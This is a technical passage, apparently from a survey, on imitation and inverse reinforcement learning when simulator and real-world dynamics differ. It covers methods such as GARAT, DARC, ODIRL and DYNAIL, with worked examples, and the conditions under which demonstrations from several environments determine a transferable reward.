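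Giving a whole demonstration a single weight also wastes its good parts. Burnwal and colleagues describe a method where a high-level policy picks a later state from the demonstration as the next goal, so it can skip a stretch that the learner can't follow. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025) weights each step separately in a task where a robot inserts a pipette. Its successor, *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), drops steps below a threshold, and drops the whole demonstration if too many in a row fall below it.

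*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest method, which trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the transitions the robot has experienced so far. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar transitions badly, so a large error on a demonstrated transition suggests that the robot can't make it. The method gives such transitions less weight when training the discriminator. It needs neither a separate tracking policy nor a model of the robot's dynamics.

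At first, a transition that the robot can't make looks the same as one it hasn't tried. In a test with a speed-limited point, the average weight of the feasible demonstrations rose from 0.14 after 100 rounds of training to 0.92 after 3,000, while the weight of the demonstrations that broke the limit rose from 0.02 to 0.14. The learner reached the goal in 90% of trials, compared with 15% for GAIfO. The method depends on exploration, since a feasible motion that the robot never tries will keep a low weight.

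Takebayashi and colleagues then recorded 30 human demonstrations of walking up to an object and picking it up, deliberately including movements too fast or too steeply tilted for a four-legged robot. They trained in a simulator and tested on the real robot, which succeeded in 70 to 80% of trials, compared with 10 to 30% for GAIfO and a method that weights demonstrations by quality. Each target setting had only ten trials, but the gap is large. The estimate ignores the surroundings, so it would not detect when an obstacle or rough ground makes a familiar movement impossible.

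When the learner practises in a simulator, all these methods measure what is feasible there. If the simulated motors are weaker than the real ones, the learner will discard jumps the real robot could make, and if they are stronger, it will learn a jump that fails on the real robot.

### Changing the simulator instead

The opposite approach, which roboticists call grounding, makes the simulator behave more like the real world and leaves the reward unchanged. Engineers often can't edit the simulator's physics, so one technique, grounded action transformation (GAT), changes the actions instead. The policy chooses an action, a learned function called an action transformer replaces it with another, and the simulator carries out the replacement. The replacement is meant to produce the next state that the original action would have led to in reality. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example,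 the transformer weakens the commands to the legs until the simulated robot fails to jump, as the real one does.

Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch*, recognised that training the transformer is itself a problem of matching observations. Real recordings show which state followed each state and action, but not which replacement action would produce that state in the simulator. The transformer plays the part of the learner, and the real world that of the expert. Their method, GARAT, works as follows:

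1. Train a policy in the unmodified simulator, using the task's known reward.
2. Run it in the target environment and record what happens.
3. Run the same policy in the simulator with the transformer switched on. Train a discriminator to tell simulated transitions from recorded ones, and reward the transformer for transitions that the discriminator takes for real. Repeat this step many times.
4. Retrain the policy in the modified simulator. If it still performs badly in the target environment, go back to step 2.

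In most of the tests, GARAT needed only a few thousand transitions from the target environment to produce a policy that matched one trained there directly on a million. On Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, GARAT used 1,000 transitions to reach over 80% of the best possible performance, while GAT reached at most 50% with ten times as many. The target "reality" was another simulator in every test, although Minitaur's was carefully built to resemble the real robot. Desai and colleagues point out that I2L needs millions of interactions in the environment where the learner practises, which would be impractical on hardware.

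GARAT takes the reward as given, but an engineer could ground a simulator before using it for IRL. In the muddy field, a transformer could make the walker stand still three quarters of the time in the mud and nowhere else, which Viano and colleagues' opponent could not do. The simulated short cut would then take 4 steps on average, as in reality, and the learned reward could account for the detour without penalizing mud.

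The transformer can learn about mud only from recordings of a robot crossing it. A robot trained in the faulty simulator to take as few steps as possible would provide many of these, because mud is quick to cross in that simulator. A robot trained on the reward with the false penalty would cross the mud on only about one trip in eight, so the simulator's error would take longer to find. Desai and colleagues warn that a grounded simulator can give false confidence, since it remains unreliable in situations its data doesn't cover.

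The theory behind GARAT also assumes that some transformer can reproduce the real dynamics perfectly. A transformer can easily weaken a command, but if the simulated motors are too weak, no command will produce a jump that the real robot can make.

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, show how hard grounding is with a real humanoid robot. Their transformer adds a correction to each action. To train it, they replay recorded real actions in the simulator and reward corrections that bring the simulated robot to the recorded state. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips. The movements overheated the motors and two robots broke, so they corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips. After retraining in the corrected simulator, the robot's average position error fell from 61 to 50 mm on a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm on a movement not in the data.

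That second result suggests that a correction can carry over to new movements, but one correction may not suit them all equally well. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) trained a separate correction for each group of similar movements and found that these fit the real robot better than one general correction.

Grounding brings the simulator closer to the robot, but it can fully remove the mismatch between the expert and the simulated robot only if the expert used the same robot, for instance by guiding its arm. If a person uses their own body to demonstrate a jump that the robot can't make, even a perfect simulator won't let the robot copy it. The engineer still has to decide which demonstrations to follow.

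## Correcting the reward for the measured difference in dynamics

Grounding changes the simulator to make it behave more like the real world. An engineer can instead leave the simulator unchanged and lower the reward whenever the learner relies on something that works only in simulation. The idea is easiest to follow in a task whose reward is already known.

### Penalties for moves that only work in simulation

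Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers). A robot practises in a simulator, the finished policy has to work in the real world, and the engineer knows the reward r. In their simplest example, the real room contains an obstacle that the simulator lacks. A robot trained on r alone heads straight for the goal and fails in the real room. DARC adds a correction to the reward of every simulated step:

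Δ(s, a, s′) = log p_real(s′ | s, a) − log p_sim(s′ | s, a).

The correction is zero where the two sets of dynamics agree and negative where an outcome is more likely in the simulator than in reality. The robot receives a large penalty for stepping through the place where the real obstacle stands, so it learns to walk around an obstacle that is missing from the simulator. Eysenbach (2020), in *Maintaining the illusion of reality*, describes the aim as keeping the agent from actions that would reveal whether it is in the simulator or the real world.

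The formula comes from comparing two distributions over trajectories. One is q(τ), the distribution that the policy produces in the simulator. The other is p(τ), the real dynamics times the exponential of the summed rewards, as in maximum-entropy IRL. DARC minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p, which is the average of log q − log p over trajectories drawn from q. The starting distribution cancels, and what remains is the average of

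Σ [log p_sim(s′ | s, a) + log π(a | s) − log p_real(s′ | s, a) − r(s, a)],

plus a constant. Making this small means making r + Δ large while keeping the policy's entropy high. Any algorithm that trains soft-optimal policies can therefore do the job once r + Δ replaces r.

### Measuring the difference with two classifiers

Nobody knows p_real, and a physics engine usually doesn't report p_sim either. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid estimating them separately. They pool transitions from both domains and train a classifier to judge whether a transition (s, a, s′) is real or simulated. By Bayes' rule, its odds are

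P(real | s, a, s′) / P(sim | s, a, s′) = [p_real(s′ | s, a) / p_sim(s′ | s, a)] × [P(real | s, a) / P(sim | s, a)].

A second classifier estimates the last factor, the odds before observing the outcome, from the state and action alone. Taking logarithms gives Δ as the log odds from the first classifier minus the log odds from the second.

Suppose a certain push leaves a block upright with probability 0.9 in reality and 0.3 in the simulator, and otherwise tips it over. The pool contains 100 real examples of this push and 1,000 simulated ones.

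| Outcome | Real examples | Simulated examples | Odds of "real" given the outcome | Odds before the outcome | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 90 | 300 | 0.3 | 0.1 | log 3 = 1.10 |
| Tipped over | 10 | 700 | 0.014 | 0.1 | log 1/7 = −1.95 |

An upright block probably comes from the simulator, because most of the data does. With the first classifier alone, its correction would be log 0.3 = −1.20, which penalises the outcome that is more likely in the real world. Leaving out the second classifier made the results considerably worse in Eysenbach and colleagues' tests.

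The classifiers also need the action as an input. In one grid test, "up" and "down" had opposite effects in the two domains in a single state. Under random behaviour, the moves from that state look the same in both domains unless the action is included. DARC solved the task in 80% of trials, while MATL, an older method whose classifier doesn't use actions, never solved it.

### What the simulator has to permit

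DARC assumes that every transition possible in reality is also possible in the simulator, so p_sim(s′ | s, a) must be above zero wherever p_real(s′ | s, a) is. The simulator may also allow transitions that are impossible in reality, such as moving through the space where the simulator is missing the obstacle.

The short cut across the muddy field takes 4 steps in reality but 1 in the simulator. A one-step crossing is impossible in reality, so a DARC learner gets a prohibitive penalty for it and correctly takes the 2-step detour. But if a fallen tree lengthens the detour to 5 steps, the learner will still take it, even though crossing the mud is now quicker, because the correction can't add the real 4-step crossing to the simulator.

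Eysenbach and colleagues prove a bound on how much return DARC's policy can lose in the real world. The correction in effect limits the total KL divergence between simulated and real dynamics along an episode to some amount ε. Let R_max be the largest return of any trajectory, with entropy included. If the best real-world policy's returns in the simulator and the real world differ by at most 2R_max√(ε/2), then DARC's policy earns at most 4R_max√(ε/2) less than that policy in the real world. With ε = 0.02, the bound allows a loss of 40% of R_max.

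The size of the penalty also doesn't depend on how much reward is at stake. Suppose walking across the wet patch with a tray saves 2 steps, each worth 1, but a spill reduces the reward by 100. Half of all crossings end in a spill in reality, but only 1% do in the simulator. Averaged over simulated outcomes, the correction is −0.64. A simulated crossing is therefore worth 2 − 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 more than going around, so the learner chooses to cross. In reality, crossing is worth 48 less than going around, on average. Every outcome that is possible in reality is also possible in the simulator, so DARC's assumption holds, but ε is too large for the guarantee to be useful. Multiplying the correction by a large number would keep the learner off the wet patch, but also away from every harmless inaccuracy in the simulator.

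### Practising on the weaker body

In three of the original experiments, a simulated arm, half-cheetah and ant practised with all their joints working and then had to perform with one disabled. In a fourth, the half-cheetah met an obstacle that was absent during practice. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat a policy trained directly in the deployment domain, with 5 to 10 times less experience there. In the experiments with a disabled joint, the penalty is meant to stop the learner relying on that joint.

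Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, reversed the direction by training the learner with the disabled joint and then deploying it in an intact body. They also tried raising gravity by 50% at deployment. The table shows the average returns of DARC and their own method, DARAIL, in each domain.

| Body and change | DARC, training domain | DARC, deployment domain | DARAIL, deployment domain |
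|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, joint disabled in practice | 6,995 | 4,133 | 7,067 |
| Ant, joint disabled 80% of the time in practice | 5,197 | 4,280 | 5,357 |
| Walker, joint disabled 80% of the time in practice | 3,896 | 2,669 | 4,366 |
| Half-cheetah, stronger gravity at deployment | 4,897 | 653 | 4,093 |
| Ant, stronger gravity at deployment | 2,170 | 1,587 | 3,472 |
| Walker, stronger gravity at deployment | 4,130 | 257 | 4,409 |

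DARC's policy, trained on a half-cheetah with a disabled joint, lost between 18% and 41% of its return when moved to the intact body. The two bodies differ only in that joint, so the loss must come from commands to the joint that the disabled body ignored and the intact body carried out. Guo and colleagues trace the failure to DARC's guarantee, which assumes that the best policy for the intact body earns similar returns in both domains. Here that policy uses the joint, so it does badly when the joint is disabled.

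DARAIL treats DARC's simulated trajectories as demonstrations. It trains a second policy to pass through the same states under the real dynamics, using one real step for every 100 simulated steps and reweighting the simulated steps by p_real / p_sim. This suits DARC's objective, which makes simulated trajectories resemble good real ones but doesn't require the same actions to produce them in reality.

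The correction can also fail gradually as the domains become less alike. In *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024) added noise to the outcomes in each domain and varied how much the two noise distributions overlapped. DARC's performance dropped sharply as the overlap shrank. Their remedy, DADS, samples simulated transitions more often if they are likelier in reality, interpolates between these and real transitions to create new ones, and applies DARC's correction to the result. It did better than DARC on most tasks, although a blend of two possible transitions may itself be impossible. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a broader benchmark that changes friction, gravity, joint ranges and limb sizes. It compared several methods, including DARC, and none was best across all the changes. All these tests moved policies from one simulator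 to another.

### Learning the corrected reward from real demonstrations

DARC needs a known reward, whereas off-dynamics inverse reinforcement learning (ODIRL), introduced by Kang and colleagues, learns one in the simulator from real demonstrations and limited interaction with the real environment. They start from the idea that the learned reward should encourage both imitation of the expert and actions that suit the difference in dynamics between the simulator and the real environment.

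The derivation uses a surrogate expert, a hypothetical agent in the simulator whose trajectories have the same distribution as the real expert's. (I2L also has a surrogate, but that one is a collection of the learner's actual attempts.) The question is which reward f the surrogate would have to be pursuing. Under the maximum-entropy formula, each step multiplies the weight of a real trajectory by p_real × exp r and that of a simulated one by p_sim × exp f. The two distributions agree if these factors are equal at every step, which gives

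f = r + log p_real − log p_sim = r + Δ.

This is DARC's reward with a learned r. For the block, f adds 1.10 to the reward when the block stays upright and subtracts 1.95 when it tips over. The formula then gives staying upright a weight of 0.3 × e^1.10 = 0.9 and tipping over a weight of 0.7 × e^−1.95 = 0.1, which are their real-world probabilities.

To learn f, Kang and colleagues build the measured difference into AIRL's discriminator. For f to end up as the corrected reward, the discriminator has to take the correction out again before it compares f with the policy. In AIRL's notation, a discriminator that does this is

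D = exp(f − αΔ) / (exp(f − αΔ) + π(a | s)).

The scaling factor α sets the weight of the correction. The derivation gives α = 1, and α = 0 brings back AIRL. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The policy acts in the simulator and, much less often, in the demonstration domain. The experiments used one real rollout for every 30 or 100 simulated ones.
2. Two classifiers train on the results and estimate Δ, as in DARC.
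3. The discriminator trains to separate the demonstrations from the policy's simulated trajectories, which updates f.
4. The policy trains in the simulator on the learned reward.

### Problems with the derivation

Kang and colleagues derive f by minimising a KL divergence between the real expert's trajectories and the surrogate's. Both averages in that divergence should run over the expert's trajectories, but their derivation takes the second over the surrogate's. The result is a difference between two entropies, which can be zero even when the distributions do not overlap. For example, an expert who always turns left and a surrogate who always turns right both have zero entropy. Taking both averages over the expert's trajectories fixes the mistake. The divergence then reaches its minimum when the distributions match, and matching them gives the same f as before.

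A more serious difficulty is that a learner chooses its actions but not their outcomes. The corrected reward gives the right weights in the formula, but the simulated block still tips 70% of the time, however large the reward for keeping it upright. As with the gamble in the first section, the product formula describes a soft-optimal agent exactly only when the dynamics are deterministic. If the simulator and the world are both deterministic and the same action leads to different states in each, Δ is infinite. The formula is therefore exact only where the correction is zero or infinite. DARC's derivation avoids this problem because it requires only the closest policy available in the simulator, not a perfect match.

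The correction also depends on the next state, while ODIRL's f takes only the state and action as inputs. At best, f can learn an average of Δ over outcomes, and that average depends on which domain the outcomes come from. The average is 0.9 × 1.10 − 0.1 × 1.95 = 0.79 over real outcomes of the push and 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 1.95 = −1.03 over simulated outcomes. The first average is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and the second is minus a KL divergence, so it is never positive.

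Suppose the expert doesn't mind whether the block tips over and is indifferent between this push and another that the simulator models correctly, and so uses each half the time. A soft-optimal learner will choose the first push only 26% of the time if its reward includes the simulated average, and 69% of the time if its reward includes the real average. The correction causes this error, since an uncorrected learner would choose the first push 50% of the time, because confusing two equally good outcomes does not change the inferred reward.

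The journal version, *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the method as giving higher rewards to demonstrations that do not exploit discrepancies between the domains. This is true when the correction is averaged over simulated outcomes, where it penalises an action more the further apart the domains are. Averaged over the outcomes in the demonstrations, the correction instead raises the reward, and does so most for the actions that the simulator gets most wrong.

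The last problem arises when the expert makes a move that the simulator forbids, so p_sim is zero and the correction is plus infinity. Kang and colleagues' own maze is an example. Its wall is wider in the simulator than in the demonstration domain, so a path just past the end of the real wall runs into the simulated one. In the demonstration, stepping forwards at that point gets an infinite bonus. When the simulated learner takes the same step, it hits the wall and stays where it is. That outcome is impossible in the demonstration domain, so it gets an infinite penalty. Since f does not take the next state as an input, the bonus and the penalty apply to the same value of f. In practice the classifiers' estimates stay finite, and the value f settles at depends on how long the classifiers have trained and how often the learner walks into the wall.

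### What the experiments tested

Kang and colleagues tested ODIRL on the maze and on a half-cheetah and an ant whose joints work in the demonstration domain but are partly disabled in the simulator. They compared it with GAIL, AIRL, I2L and SAIL, and report that ODIRL was effective and scaled to high-dimensional tasks. They used three random seeds, which is few for adversarial methods because their scores often vary a lot between runs.

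GAIL did better than AIRL in these tests, although AIRL was designed for transfer. This is less surprising given how the methods were trained. AIRL is meant to learn its reward in the expert's environment, but here both methods trained in the simulator with the mismatch in dynamics already present, and neither reused a reward.

A disabled joint in the simulator doesn't respond to commands, so an action has the same outcome there as on the real robot only if it sends that joint no command. Penalizing unrealistic transitions therefore trains the policy not to command the joint. This doesn't change how the robot moves in the simulator, which raises the question of what the correction contributes. It would matter if the policy were transferred back to the intact body, which would carry out any commands that had no effect in simulation.

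Kang and colleagues did not test that step, because they scored policies only in the domain where the learner trained. Guo and colleagues tested the same direction of mismatch with a known reward, and DARC's policies lost a substantial part of their return on the intact body. ODIRL must also learn the reward, so there is little reason to expect it to transfer better.

Kang and colleagues also ran an ablation on the factor α, which matters because the correction and the reward come from separate networks with separate errors. Setting α too low gives ordinary imitation under the wrong physics, while setting it too high gives a learner that mainly avoids discrepancies. The right value is hard to find without the true reward, which is unavailable in any real application.

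### Adding the correction to imitation

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, use the same correction for a different purpose. Their method, DYNAIL, returns a policy and doesn't claim to produce a reusable reward. At every step in the training domain, the learner receives

log D − log(1 − D) + ηΔ,

where D is a discriminator's output, as in GAIL, and η plays the part of ODIRL's α. The first two terms reward the learner for resembling the expert, and the third penalises transitions that the expert's environment would be unlikely to produce. Because the correction goes straight into the learner's reward for a transition that has just happened, it can depend on the next state. This avoids the conflict between bonuses and penalties in ODIRL's f.

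DYNAIL reverses DARC's support assumption and requires the demonstration domain to permit whatever the training domain permits. This is because DYNAIL averages over the learner's own trajectories, so a demonstrated move that the simulator forbids never enters the calculation. At the widened wall, only the penalty for bumping into it remains, which gives the learner a reason to keep clear. But bumping is impossible in the demonstration domain, so this case breaks DYNAIL's assumption too, and the penalty is in principle infinite. According to the paper's appendix, deterministic physics simulators such as MuJoCo, the software behind most of these benchmarks, may violate the assumption. In practice DYNAIL clips Δ to lie between −5 and 5, so an outcome that is 150 times likelier in the simulator than in reality gets the same penalty as one that could never happen in reality.

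DYNAIL doesn't need the learner to practice in the demonstration domain. Its two classifiers learn the real dynamics from the demonstrations alone (40 trajectories in the experiments). This is a big practical advantage over ODIRL, but it limits what the classifiers can learn. If the learner tries an action that the expert never took in that state, the data contain no real outcome to compare with, so the network has to extrapolate to estimate Δ. Early in training, most of the learner's actions are of this kind.

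The researchers tested an ant with one or two crippled legs, a half-cheetah, an arm and a humanoid each with a disabled joint, a four-legged robot on a slippery floor, and a half-cheetah with an obstacle behind it. In every test with a mismatch, DYNAIL had higher returns than all the baselines, which included GAIfO and AIRL with and without the state-only restriction. Without a mismatch, all the methods did well on the ant, and DYNAIL's lead grew with the number of crippled legs. Each curve on the ant averages 20 trials, far more than Kang and colleagues ran.

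On the half-cheetah with the obstacle, DYNAIL beat a policy trained on the true reward. That reward is given for running in either direction, and running backwards is easier to learn, so the policy trained on it tended to run backwards until it hit the obstacle. DYNAIL had demonstrations of running forwards. Its advantage here came from having demonstrations, so the result is weak evidence about the correction.

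DYNAIL's theorem applies to running the learned policy in the demonstration domain. It bounds how far the policy's occupancy measure there would be from the expert's, compared with that of the best policy for the training domain. The bound grows with γ/(1 − γ) and with the mismatch that this best policy encounters. The experiments instead measure return in the training domain, which the theorem does not bound.

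Liu, Liu and colleagues offer a way to choose η without the true reward. They train one policy for each of several values of η, then train a classifier to distinguish each policy's transitions from the demonstrations. They use the classifier's output to estimate the KL divergence between the two, and keep the η with the smallest divergence. On the ant with one crippled leg, policies with a smaller divergence also had higher returns. The rule selects the policy most like the expert, so it suits tasks where the expert's movements still work well under the new dynamics. On the muddy field with the fallen tree, it would pick the wrong walker if the demonstrations came from before the tree fell.

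### Later responses to the same gap

Later work has mostly addressed individual weaknesses. In *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the theory behind adversarial IRL with shaping no longer applies in stochastic environments. They build an estimated transition model into the shaping term and use maximum causal entropy, which does not assume that the agent chooses random outcomes. ODIRL's derivation could be repaired the same way, though it would also need a model for each of its two domains.

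*Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes ASOR, which imitates the expert only on states that remain reachable when the dynamics change, instead of correcting the reward at demonstrated states that the learner can't reach. In the maze, this would exclude the part of the path that the simulated wall covers and so remove the infinite bonus.

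*Learning When to Stop* (2026) lets the policy stop acting wherever it lacks support. The learner has demonstrations with actions from one environment and recordings of an expert's states, without actions, from another. The policy must rarely stop in the first environment and must match the expert whenever it acts in the second. Stopping is a poor option for a robot in the middle of a task, but it avoids a problem with all the corrections, which must assign a number to outcomes that one of the domains has never produced.

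### Why the corrected reward is not the expert's own

Eysenbach and colleagues ran an experiment in which the task reward was zero. A simulated humanoid practised in episodes that lasted 300 steps even if it fell, while in the deployment domain a fall ended the episode. The correction penalised falls that didn't end the episode, because they were impossible in the deployment domain. The humanoid learned to stay upright for nearly the whole episode. Someone who inspected the corrected reward would wrongly conclude that the designer had asked it to stand.

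The same thing happens when the reward comes from a person. For the person with the tray, the corrected reward includes a penalty for crossing one part of the floor, because safe crossings are rarer in the real room than in the simulator. A better simulator would shrink that penalty, and a perfect one would remove it, even though the person's wishes had not changed. If an engineer used the corrected reward in a third room with a dry floor, the robot would still avoid the spot that was wet in the real room.

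Subtracting the correction again also fails to recover the expert's reward. When ODIRL's f is unrestricted, the subtraction leaves the expert's advantage under the real dynamics, as in AIRL without its restriction to states.

In the example with swapped outcomes, suppose the original environment is the real world and the swapped one is the simulator. In the simulator, L and R each lead to a state that the same action could never reach in the real world, so both get the same clipped penalty, and the advantage still favours L by 9. The learner therefore chooses L, which is the right choice in the real world, although it is wrong in the simulator. A learner trained in the simulator on the expert's own reward would choose R in the real world.

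## Demonstrations gathered under several dynamics

With demonstrations from only one environment, a learner can't tell whether the expert presses L to reach X or because the expert likes pressing L. The learner can tell if it also sees the expert act after the outcomes of L and R are swapped. An expert who likes pressing L will keep pressing it, while an expert who wants to reach X will switch to R.

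If the expert is soft-optimal, we can calculate the gap in Q between L and R in state A from its odds of choosing each. In the original environment, this gap is d + g, where d is the extra reward for pressing L itself and g is the discounted difference in value between X and Y. The expert's odds show that d + g = 9. The expert's reward fits this, with d = 0 and g = 9, but so does the advantage, with d = 9 and g = 0. After the swap, L leads to Y, so the gap becomes d − g, which the odds show is −9. Only d = 0 and g = 9 satisfy both equations.

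The reward remains ambiguous in one way, because adding the same bonus to both actions in A doesn't change the agent's behavior. In both environments, the agent leaves A after one step and never returns. The bonus would affect behavior only in a third environment where the agent could stay in A to keep collecting it.

### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues prove the general result. One policy determines the reward only up to shaping, so if the same expert acts under dynamics p₁ and p₂, a reward that explains both policies can differ from the expert's only by something that is a shaping term in both environments. This requires two potentials with

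v₁(s) − γ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = v₂(s) − γ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

for every state and action. Constant potentials always satisfy the equation, and they only add a constant to the reward. If no others do, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities between states in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Stack the blocks

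[ I − γP₁ₐ   I − γP₂ₐ ]

for all the actions on top of each other. With n states, the resulting matrix has 2n columns. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when its rank is 2n − 1. A rank of 2n is impossible because the constants always survive. The swapped example has three states, so it would need a rank of 5, but its rank is 4 because of the free bonus in A.

In 100 trials with random transitions between 18 states, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid in which moves went to a random neighbouring cell 20% or 40% of the time.

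In these tests, nearly every transition differed between the two environments. Smaller changes reveal much less about the reward. If a potential has the same average over next states in both environments for every state-action pair, it gives the same shaping term in both, and the second set of demonstrations can't rule it out. When the environments differ in only k state-action pairs, this condition puts at most k constraints on the n values of the potential, so at least n − k independent shaping terms remain. For example, changing the outcomes of 10 state-action pairs in an environment with 100 states leaves at least 90.

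The expert could also stay in one environment and act with two discount factors. This works if constant potentials are the only ones whose average over next states is the same for every action. With a single expert, a state-only reward needs the same condition to be unique, and AIRL's decomposability condition was an attempt to state it.

Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many environments the expert acts in. Suppose a walker dislikes rain but can't affect the weather. Rain lowers the return of every route equally, so the walker's choice of route never reveals the dislike. Rolland and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state.

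Restricting the form of the reward can remove this ambiguity. In a model of a firm choosing how much to invest, the state combines the firm's capital with productivity shocks that it can't influence. Observing firms under two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 that the condition required. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, all known features, the demonstrations determined it exactly.

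### Transfer to one particular environment

A learner that will act in one known environment doesn't need to know the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that any reward that fits demonstrations from two environments leads to an optimal policy in a third if every shaping term common to the first two is also a shaping term in the third. Otherwise, some reward that fits the demonstrations leads to a suboptimal policy there. For example, an unknown dislike of rain doesn't matter where the agent can't control the weather.

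They tested this on a grid where a wind pushes the agent one extra cell in a random direction. The agent can't affect the wind, so no number of experts could determine the reward. But after four experts had acted under different wind patterns, further experts added no information, and the learned reward produced the optimal policy under a new pattern. In the investment model, a reward learned at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 also worked at 0.6.

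### Environments that are too similar

These results assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly, but real demonstrations give only estimates. Cao and colleagues warned that small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the solution unless the equations are well conditioned. The rank doesn't measure how well conditioned they are.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that recovering a transferable reward can fail badly even with only two states and two actions. The expert's reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and γ = 0.9. In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In the second, every action leads there with probability 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 does so with probability 0.25 + β, where β is small.

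The expert has no control over the first environment and almost none over the second, so it acts almost at random in both. The opposite reward, −1 in state 1, therefore explains the behaviour almost as well as the expert's own. Yet the rank condition holds for every β above zero.

In the new environment, action 0 keeps the agent in state 0, while action 1 takes it to state 1, where it stays forever. (The paper's formula puts this choice in state 1 instead, but its numerical results match the version described here.) The table shows how often a soft-optimal agent chooses action 0 in state 0 when β = 0.01.

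| Environment | With the expert's reward | With the opposite reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| New | 21% | 96% |

An observer would need roughly 200,000 choices from the second environment to tell 49.8% from 50.2% reliably. In the new environment, an agent with the opposite reward loses about 4.81 on average, out of a best possible return of about 16.2, with entropy included in both figures. The whole loss comes from the half of episodes that start in state 0, where the agent usually stays.

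### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different two environments are. Each reward can be treated as a point in space, with rewards that differ only by a constant sharing a point. In the two-state example, the rewards that explain the expert in each environment form a straight line, and the two lines cross at the expert's reward. With limited data, each line widens into a strip, and the learned reward can lie anywhere the strips overlap. This overlap is small when the strips cross at a wide angle, but long and thin when they are nearly parallel, so the learned reward may then be far from the expert's.

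If each strip extends a distance w on either side of its line and the lines cross at angle θ, the farthest point of the overlap is w / sin(θ/2) from the expert's reward. With w = 0.1, this distance is 0.2 at an angle of 60° and 5.7 at an angle of 2°.

With more states, the lines become higher-dimensional spaces, and describing how they meet takes several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The first principal angle between two environments is always zero, because both sets of shaping terms include the constants. The second is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

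### Two guarantees

The first theorem covers two experts with the same reward in different environments. Suppose each expert's policy comes within ε of the best possible return under the learned reward. In any environment with the same states and actions, a policy trained on the learned reward then loses at most

C × ε / sin²(θ₂/2)

on the expert's reward, where θ₂ is the second principal angle and C depends on the problem. The more the experts' environments differ, the better the guarantee.

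The second theorem covers a single expert and bounds the loss in a new environment by a constant times the larger of two terms. The first term shrinks as the learned reward explains the expert better. The second is D² sin²(θ_max), where D is the largest distance between two allowed rewards and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. More demonstrations can't reduce the second term, but it goes to zero as the two environments become identical.

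A reward learned in the environment where the expert acted should still work in a simulator that is only slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate's warning about tiny errors in the dynamics doesn't apply here, because the learner infers a bounded reward under the right dynamics.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's upper bound on sin(θ_max) is informative only when the two dynamics are very similar. The bound is γ/(1 − γ) × √(states/actions) times the spectral norm of the difference between the two transition matrices. With γ = 0.9, 100 states and 4 actions, it is 45 times that norm, so it is informative only when the norm is below about 0.02.

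The theorem for two experts also has an enormous constant. In the two-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the published formula multiplies ε by about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ even at the best possible angle. With Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness, the factor is still about 3.5 × 10¹². The number of demonstrations Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm needs grows as 1/ε², so no realistic dataset could make this guarantee useful. They acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and note that these are worst-case values.

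The researchers tested this prediction on a six-by-six grid, where one expert acted in a north wind and another in an east wind. The wind pushed the agent one extra cell with a probability set between 1% and 100%, and stronger wind made the two environments more different. The researchers then trained new policies on the learned reward, both in a south wind and on a windless grid with the four movement actions rearranged. As predicted, stronger wind during the demonstrations improved transfer to both, especially the rearranged grid. Each expert provided between 1,000 and a million demonstrations of 100 steps, and the researchers acknowledge that the method needs a lot of data.

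### Choosing where the expert should act

When demonstrations are hard to obtain, it makes sense to collect them under the dynamics where they are most informative. Villin and colleagues let the learner pick one of a fixed set of dynamics in each round and receive one or more demonstrations under it.

They measure information by how strongly a small change in the reward would affect the expert's behaviour under given dynamics. This is the curvature of the best achievable return as a function of the reward. When the curvature is high, a few demonstrations are enough to detect the change, but when it is zero, no number of demonstrations will help because the behaviour stays the same. Shaping has zero curvature, and so does changing the reward of a state the expert can't reach.

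The best place to ask for a demonstration depends on what earlier demonstrations have already revealed. For each available set of dynamics, the algorithm considers every possible change to the reward and calculates

information from one round here / information collected so far.

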